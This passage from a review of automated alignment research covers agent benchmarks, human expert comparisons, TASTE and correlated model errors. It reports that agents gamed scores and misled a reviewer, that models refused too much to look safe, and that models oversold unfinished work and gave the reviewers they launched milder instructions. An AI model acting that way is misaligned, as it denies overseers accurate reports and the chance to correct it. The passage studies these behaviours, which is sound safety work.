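Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. These researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues then implemented the methods and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The following results are from the first version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

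| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best human idea | Hours until the agents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 51% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (giving harmful help when a prompt disguises the request) | 67% | 10% | 14.5 |
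| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No ideas collected | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23%, but failed the capability check | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | No ideas collected | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No ideas collected | – |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 12% | 7.4 |

The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

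But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. This is a serious disadvantage under a geometric mean, because a promising idea that slightly worsens one benchmark scores zero. An agent could see such a mistake on the leaderboard and fix it in the next attempt. The agents' figure is also somewhat too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

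The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which results are compared. Anthropic reported in August that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, a lead of 65 points. The first figure averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82%. That was 31 points more than the best human idea that passed the capability check, which closed 51%, and 14 points more than another human idea that closed 68% but failed the check. The agents were ahead in every comparison, but the 65-point lead gives a rather misleading picture of what a good researcher can do in a day.

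The best human idea on deception and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. This suggests that, at least on deception, the agents won mainly by testing and refining an idea that people had also thought of.

### How teams settled on the same ideas

Agents that worked together tended to end up with similar methods. Both studies measured this by sorting methods into families and calculating the Shannon entropy,

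$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of methods in family $i$. The entropy is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 3 bits if the methods are spread evenly over eight families.

In the April study, Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions. These agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline but well short of the other team's 0.97. Each condition had only one team, so chance may explain part of the difference.

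The August teams narrowed their methods even more. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, which the agents read before they started. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different family of methods about halfway through because it worked better.

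Here narrowing did not measurably lower the score. Chen and colleagues ran 21 more teams on jailbreaks. Seven started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea) but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest scores, though the differences were within the margin of error.

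In a larger comparison, thirty runs that each started from a researcher's idea again did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents could choose well among known methods without help. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every agent had read a survey of methods that people had published.

The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether variety helps. One likely reason is that the August agents worked on well-studied failures, for which the literature already suggested good methods. The April agents had a problem on which published methods did poorly, and it makes sense to search more widely when nobody knows which methods will work. The August result is also based on more runs.

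Narrowing also creates a risk that no score can show. If 98% of the methods use one technique, 200 successful methods don't provide 200 independent reasons to trust it. If the technique has a harmful side effect that no benchmark measures, almost every method on the leaderboard will have that side effect.

Chen and colleagues also made agents propose novel methods, by rejecting proposals that another model judged too predictable. The resulting methods scored as well as the usual ones or better. The researchers then checked them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations with another and tries to bring out bad behaviour. They found that two methods with similar scores can lead to quite different behaviour. The novel method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking, but it was worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training.

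It is also unclear how much the agents gained from sharing their findings or from having a written survey of the literature. On sycophancy, a team with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap and a team without it closed 17.1%. Among teams without internet access, the one with a survey closed 29.4% and the one without closed 20.7%. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than these differences. The highest of the four scores also came from a team without internet access, which would be odd if the scores were precise.

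### How often agents gamed their scores

Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of how the agents developed each of their 1,601 methods, including their reasoning. The monitor found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, an agent built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fit more than one category). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as results.

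The figures are encouraging, but 2.4% is only the rate of cheating that the monitor found. Claude models did both the research and the monitoring, so they may have missed the same things. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

Later work suggests that how often models game the score depends heavily on the kind of task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models gamed the score in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow tasks such as optimising a piece of code. Every model gamed the score on at least three tasks.

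The open-ended tasks gave agents more control over how to evaluate their own work and what to report. Chen and colleagues kept evaluation in a separate system that their agents couldn't touch, which may be one reason their cheating rate was low. The two studies define cheating differently, so 2.4% and 30.5% are not directly comparable. The tenfold difference within the second study is more informative, because the same models did both kinds of task. Gaming is also probably easier to catch on a narrow task than on an open-ended one, so the true difference could be larger.

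*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) offers some evidence against the worry that selecting agents by their scores will produce agents that cheat. It describes a series of agents whose versions were kept or dropped based on a numeric grade. On 38 tasks of a kind not used in the selection, later agents gamed the score less often than earlier ones. But these tasks involved writing fast, numerically correct code for graphics chips, so they belong to the narrow kind on which gaming was already rare in the other study.

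### What held-out tests caught

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents as a held-out test, so it played no part in developing the methods. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no training in almost all the Petri conversations. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and did not just learn to pass particular benchmarks.

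The same kind of test also showed how easily a single benchmark can make a method look more successful than it is. Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with one benchmark instead of the usual set. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure. The negative figure means the model got worse. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each with a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own scores, but on average their best methods made almost no difference on the other teams' benchmarks.

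Refusals also produced false successes, because a model that refuses nearly everything looks very safe on a jailbreak benchmark. These teams therefore had to keep the model answering a minimum share of harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this requirement closed 80% of the gap, while those that met it closed 29%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

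Agents will push right up to the limit of a check like this. Chen and colleagues ran two teams of twelve agents for a week on larger models, with a single score covering ten failures. On the smaller of the two models, the best method to pass every check scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0, mostly because the rejected one refused more. Both teams' winning models had measured refusal ratings slightly worse than the limit and passed only because the limit fell within the margin of error. A winner that barely passes is unsurprising when agents submit hundreds of models.

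The capability check in the main study had a similar weakness. It could detect a fall in instruction-following only if the fall was larger than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered instruction-following for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all the methods passed the check. Any single fall could have been chance, but ten out of ten is very hard to explain by chance. Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the methods preserved general capability. They now write that the methods largely preserve it, and they have dropped "reliably" from the title.

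The gains near the top of the leaderboard may also have achieved little. Chen and colleagues used Petri to rate four of the deception methods from different places on the leaderboard, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model got 7.5. A method from the bottom of the leaderboard got 8.1, so it had made the model worse even though its benchmark score was positive. A method from the middle got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, too, most of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. With only four methods rated for each of the two failures, this evidence is suggestive at best, but agents may have spent much of their time raising the score without making the model any safer.

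### A Claude model trains a slightly stronger one

In most of the study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. The companies' plan depends on the reverse, with each generation of agents helping to align a more capable successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only a small part of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 points to Sonnet's 156 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks.

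Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap using around 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic describes Sonnet's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

Sonnet 5 worked directly on ten failures as measured by Petri, and that figure comes from a final comparison that also used Petri and the same ten failures. Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many other problems, which the comparison didn't measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, but it does show that an agent can make fast progress on a slightly stronger model when somebody has already decided what to measure.

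### What held-out tests cannot catch

A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new material. Suppose the correct solutions in a set of mathematics problems happen to be longer than the wrong ones. A model could learn to choose the longer solution without understanding any mathematics. If the researchers then test it on harder problems from another competition, but collect the solutions in the same way, the longer solution will probably still be the correct one. The model will pass, and the researchers will conclude that it has learned something general.

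In the April study, Wen and colleagues built separate tests from different or harder questions to see whether methods would generalise. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these tests too. The researchers learned of the patterns by examining what the agents did, and could not have learned of them from the scores alone. They recommend developing methods on several kinds of data and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

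This should help, but the new data also has to differ in a way that exposes the shortcut, which is hard to arrange when nobody has noticed the shortcut. In the August study, the hidden benchmark for power seeking consisted of new games from a collection the agents were already using, and the one for privacy used a different regulation from the same benchmark. These are reasonable tests of whether a method works in new situations, but they can't reveal a mistake in how the benchmark's makers defined power seeking or privacy. Petri is more independent because it generates new situations. But in the main study Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them, and a blind spot common to Claude models could affect the researchers, the monitor and the judge at once.

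Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. Their agents could not work on a failure that has no benchmark, perhaps because it is very rare or appears only in the newest models. Agents are not yet good at building the missing benchmarks alone. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that an agent working without human direction built a benchmark so easy that a leading model scored 98 out of 100. For now, people have to decide which failures are worth measuring, and there is no score for the quality of those decisions.

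## Alignment research without a score: how well people and models judge it

Choosing which failures to measure is one of many decisions in alignment research that have no score. Researchers also choose between proposed projects, work out what an experiment shows, and judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. These questions may have right answers, but usually nobody can find them in time.

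### Why nobody can run the decisive test

A drug company can test a new drug on patients or on cells in a dish. Testing on patients gives better evidence of what the drug does, but some of them may die. Griffin (2026) uses a similar comparison to describe a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this trade-off may be much worse for alignment research than for capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at their tasks.

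Suppose an agent proposes a way to make a model better at programming. Experts may disagree about whether the idea is promising, but the company can try it and see whether the model's benchmark scores rise. Even a document about company culture, in Griffin's example, might eventually show its worth in the company's profits. Such feedback can be slow, and it can cost money or cause legal trouble, but a bad idea seldom does damage that the company can't undo. (Griffin doesn't claim that making AI more capable is safe, only that finding out whether an idea worked usually is.)

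The matching test in alignment would be to release a possibly misaligned superintelligent system, see whether a catastrophe follows, and retrain the system if it does. After a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to retrain it. Asking human reviewers whether a piece of alignment research looks good is much safer, but Griffin doubts that optimising for their approval is wise.

This seems right about the most dangerous failures, but not about all of alignment. Companies have released models that cheat on tests or exaggerate what they have done, users have noticed, and the companies have been able to train the next model differently. That feedback is direct and, so far, fairly safe. But it comes from systems that people can still correct, and the most important question is about systems they might not be able to correct. Researchers can only argue about how much the first kind of system reveals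 about the second.

Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. If they can't, automated capabilities research could advance faster than automated alignment research, even if the alignment problem is solvable.

### From an honesty test to a claim about deployment

Without the decisive test, researchers measure a proxy and then judge what it implies. Suppose a team of agents wants to know whether a model lies. The agents collect 3,000 questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. When they ask the questions again and give the model a reason to lie, such as a user who would clearly prefer a false answer, it gives no false answers.

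Part of what follows is arithmetic. If the model lies on a share $p$ of questions like these, and each question is an independent draw, the chance of seeing no lies in 3,000 questions is

$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

This is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1%, and smaller when $p$ is larger. The agents can therefore be fairly confident that the model lies on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions, and anyone can check the calculation. (That would still allow almost a thousand lies in a million questions.)

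But the company wants to know whether the model will be honest once it is in use. To answer that, somebody has to make a series of judgements.

| Claim | What somebody has to judge | What evidence could help |
|---|---|---|
| The model told no lies in the test | Whether an evasive answer, or a true but misleading one, counts as a lie | A definition that suits the purpose of the test |
| It lies on fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions of this kind | What "this kind" covers, and whether the 3,000 questions represent it | New questions from people who had no part in the test |
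| It would have been as honest outside a test | Whether it recognised the test and behaved better because of it | More realistic tests, though the model may recognise those too |
| It is honest in ordinary use | Whether short questions predict what it will do in a long task when it reports on its own work | Records of real use, if readers can spot the lies |
| It will be honest when a lie would help it avoid correction | Whether good behaviour at low stakes predicts good behaviour at high stakes | No safe direct test |

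The figure of 1 in 1,000 supports only the second claim. A safety report could easily include it beside the fourth or fifth claim, where it would suggest a precision that nobody has established. If the agents ask 30,000 questions of the same kind and again find no lies, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000, but the last three claims gain little support.

### Judgements inside the code

A reviewer can see the judgements in this table and argue about them. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, argued in a reply to Leike that many others are much harder to find. An agent that writes the code for a new experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. Because these decisions run through the whole research process, people can't audit only the fuzzy work and leave the crisp work to automatic tests.

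For example, suppose an agent is testing whether a new training method makes a model more honest. The test has 900 trivia questions and 100 questions about mistakes the model made earlier in the conversation. Before training, the model lies on 10% of each set. After training, it lies on 4% of the trivia questions and 30% of the questions about its own mistakes. The agent decides to plot a single average, which falls from 10% to 6.6%, and reports that the method works.

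The code has no bug, but the model now lies three times as often about its own mistakes, which is probably what a safety team would most want to know. The agent may never have treated averaging as a decision, in which case its report wouldn't mention alternatives.

Pfau concludes that reviewers could not realistically double-check all such decisions. A rough calculation supports this. If an agent makes 50 of them in each experiment, a team that runs 200 experiments has 10,000 decisions to check. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, which is much longer than AI agents need to run the experiments.

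Most of these decisions won't matter. A reviewer could check a sample of them, or have a second agent analyse the same data without seeing the first agent's code. The second agent would help if it tended to make different decisions, but Pfau worries that agents built on one model, or on a few related ones, will tend to make the same ones. Human researchers also make many unexamined decisions, but Pfau thinks science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other.

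Pfau's argument is a good answer to Leike's observation that decisions of taste take up very little of his team's time, because people can only report the time they spend on decisions they notice. But the argument doesn't establish how often a hidden decision changes a conclusion, which matters more than how many decisions there are.

Pfau also expects agents' judgement to become less reliable as they move beyond what humans can do. Models can now learn from people who did both the checkable and the fuzzy parts of a task, such as mathematicians who proved a theorem and explained it well. There will be fewer such examples for work that no human has done, so developers will have to rely more on people's preferences between answers. This prediction about future training may prove correct, but models' measured performance has mostly been going up.

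### How often experts agree

If people are going to oversee these judgements, it matters how well they make them. In *TASTE*, a paper Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested one such judgement, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question.

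The researchers first scored the proposals alone, from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and said how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two answers to the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Random choices would have matched about 50% of the time.

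| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues highlight the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only the confident judgements. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all judgements. After discussion, only 65 of 353 comparisons came from a researcher with strong confidence. In the great majority of cases, then, one expert's preference barely predicted another's.

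That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have experts pick the best of many AI proposals. But it probably makes experts look somewhat worse than they are. They had about six minutes per proposal in the first round, and some of the proposals were outside their area. The proposals were also similar in quality, since Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones, and almost three quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3. Experts might agree much more often about a very good proposal and a very bad one.

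To find out why researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues recorded their discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Two careful people could discuss either of these at length and still disagree. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a sensible first step, while the other found it unoriginal. They understood each other's points but kept their rankings.

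### How well models match the experts

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that should be easier to judge. For each pair, one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time, which is the paper's estimate of expert accuracy. Baig and colleagues removed some pairs that repeated the same proposals, and other ways of choosing which pairs to keep gave estimates between 70% and 82%.

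The 19 models tested scored 52% on average, ranging from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Fable 5). Kimi K3 scored 59%. If 19 people decided all 92 pairs by tossing a coin, the highest scorer would typically get about 60% too.

Fable 5 probably has some real ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. The rise was similar when it scored proposals one at a time. Scores did not show the same pattern across generations of models. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, and the much more capable Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%. Both scored 62% when Baig and colleagues asked which proposal they preferred, instead of asking them to predict a researcher's preference. Such differences in score are hard to tell from noise, because there were only 92 pairs and many of them shared a proposal. Opus 5 is the newest model in the paper, so the results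 don't cover the stronger models released in the autumn.

Most of the models shared one error. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question, which the models could see. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs, including at least one from each of the eight companies. Fable 5 scored 31%, while researchers agreed with the chosen answer 82% of the time. The models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more closely, although they were instructed not to judge by this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the scores of five leading models rose by 17 points on average.

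Eighteen pairs are not many, but this is the kind of shared error that Pfau worries about. Adding more models to the panel wouldn't have corrected it, even if they came from different companies. When experts disagree, a reader at least knows that something is in doubt, whereas 16 models that lean the same way can look like strong confirmation.

Models also seem to leave some of their knowledge unused. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences followed their ratings of importance, which barely matched the researchers' preferences. This suggests that better training or instructions could improve the models' scores without adding to their knowledge.

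### Agreement is not truth

A higher score on TASTE would show that a model had become better at predicting experts' judgements, but not necessarily better at choosing research, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led to something useful. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. The standard also comes mostly from three of the ten researchers, who supplied 79 of the 92 answers marked correct. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons disagreed with the marked answer.

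In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran an informal trial in a real setting. They had a model write 40 proposals, chose the best two and entered them in the first round of selection for an Anthropic research fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. None of the reviewers knew or noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to show how good AI proposals are in general, but one did pass as an average human proposal with reviewers who had up to 30 minutes for each. Baig and colleagues take this partly as a sign that models can produce good ideas and partly as a limitation of hurried reviewing.

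Models do much better on a different measure. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments can't settle. The main test, LMCA, has 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, which experts have rated for quality. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the estimated ceiling is about 85 rather than 100.

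The other two tests don't rely on expert opinion in this way. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and the chance of both rain and wind at 40% has made a mistake, whatever the weather. The other has multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including some about situations in which a model deals with copies of itself.

Opus 5 was the best model on the combined index in August, with 73.6 points against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on LMCA around mid-2027.

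The same model led this index but did no better than chance in TASTE's main test. One reason may be that judging a single argument against detailed criteria is easier than deciding which of two projects is worth four months of work. The decision-theory questions also have definite answers, and Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right. In addition, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the LMCA arguments, and a model can learn to match one consistent rater more easily than ten who often disagree. Cooper and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other better than models agreed with them, so the ratings aren't just one person's taste. All the raters could still share a mistake.

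Researchers can check consistency without knowing the right answer, but this check can only expose errors that conflict with each other. A model that greatly underestimated every risk from AI could be perfectly consistent.

### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

The models in these tests had no work of their own to defend, but in practice an agent usually describes its own results, and its description may be misleading. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt reported in April 2026 that this happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check automatically. One was a small research project that involved reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether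 it had followed all the instructions, it typically said it had not.

Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. Their conceptual work and writing often seem low-effort. A project can therefore appear to go well for some time before the person in charge discovers how little the agents have achieved.

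A second copy of the model can review the work, and Greenblatt finds that this gives a reasonable picture in straightforward cases. In harder cases, the reviewer sometimes believes, because of the write-up, that an agent has done something it hasn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. The reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

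Greenblatt gives several good reasons to be cautious about these observations. The observations come mostly from one person's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and many people, especially at AI companies, think current models are well aligned. Greenblatt often leaves agents working alone for a long time on very difficult projects, which makes these problems more common and easier to see. Someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming would see them much less. Opus 4.6 was already better than Opus 4.5, and some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less. It is also often unclear whether a model was misleading or just not capable enough.

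Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so a comparison based on everyday use can't easily separate the two. Huang and colleagues found that models gamed open-ended research tasks ten times as often as narrow ones. That finding is consistent with Greenblatt's account and comes from counted attempts, but it doesn't fully separate difficulty in checking from difficulty in doing either. What Greenblatt describes seems likely to be real, but the account can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

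Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year, on tasks about as hard for the models of that time as today's tasks are for today's models, and a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. But Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is about as hard as doing it. If so, people could see models become more honest in all the work they can check, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the same had happened in the rest.

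### Signs of progress

By the end of 2026, agents were improving quickly at research work in general. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
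| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved faster in relative terms on the longer tasks, which usually leave more decisions to the agent. They also did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code, even though monitoring requires judging whether an odd-looking curve means trouble. Success therefore doesn't depend only on how easy the work is to check.

But the figures are estimates of whether agents finished tasks without help, which is a weaker measure for fuzzy work than for code. Somebody usually has to step in when code fails, but a task can look like a success if an agent draws a plausible, wrong conclusion from a plot and nobody steps in to correct it.

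METR, whose time estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely, has tried to measure judgement more directly. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

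The November update included tasks without checkable answers. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers judged the designs. This is close to real alignment research, where someone has to build the tests before agents can raise the scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

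Even so, the models had improved. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and by November newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness. But the improvement is clear enough, and it agrees with the steady rise in Cooper and colleagues' index. Agents seem to be getting better at fuzzy work, so poor judgement may not always hold them back.

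It is much harder to say how fast this is happening. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. On a programming task, a better model passes more tests, and researchers can extend the scale by writing harder ones. For evaluation design, METR's staff have to read each design and judge its quality. If a design had a flaw that the staff also failed to notice, they would rate it as highly as one without the flaw.

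## How a false claim becomes shared among agents

One reader may catch a flaw that another misses, so it seems sensible to ask several. A company can easily have nine copies of a model read the same safety report, and if all nine approve it, their agreement looks like strong evidence that the report is right.

How strongly agreement among agents supports a claim depends on why they agree. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake without communicating, and agents that do communicate may also pick up mistakes from one another. Keeping the agents apart would prevent them from copying mistakes, but not from making the same ones on their own.

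### Nine agents, fewer than two opinions

Suppose n agents each estimate the same quantity, and their errors have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, less cancels out, and the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally accurate:

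$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Nine agents with r = 0.5 have an effective number of 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more agents helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | 9 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
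| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the formula describes averages, and that majority votes can behave differently. Suppose nine agents are each right 70% of the time. On half of the questions they all give the same answer, and on the other half they answer independently, so r is again 0.5. The majority is right 70% of the time on the first half and about 90% on the second, or 80% overall, which is better than "1.8 opinions" suggests. But even a million agents would be right only 85% of the time, because they would all share the same wrong answer on 15% of the questions.

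Correlation also weakens peer review. Suppose an author and a reviewer each get a point wrong with probability p. The chance that both get it wrong is

$$p^2+r\,p(1-p).$$

If p is 10% and the author's and reviewer's errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If r = 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time. The reviewer is equally competent in both cases but misses more than five times as many of the author's mistakes in the second.

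### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure these correlations only on questions with known answers, since they have to know which answers are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

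Models from the same company shared more errors, as one would expect. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a more careful measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

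$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

By chance, two such models would both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that κ rose with capability. Harder questions explained only a little of the rise.

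This trend is partly offset because better models make fewer errors in total. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors correlate at r = 0.4, both are wrong on about 17% of questions. If two better models are each wrong on 5% and their errors correlate at r = 0.8, both are wrong on about 4%. However, a second opinion catches a smaller proportion of the better models' errors, since 81% of each model's errors are shared, compared with 58% for the weaker pair.

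Shared errors also distort how models grade each other, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Models more similar to the judge still received higher marks after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This is a reason for caution about studies in which Claude models did the research, monitored it and judged the results.

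### Different companies, different prompts and more votes

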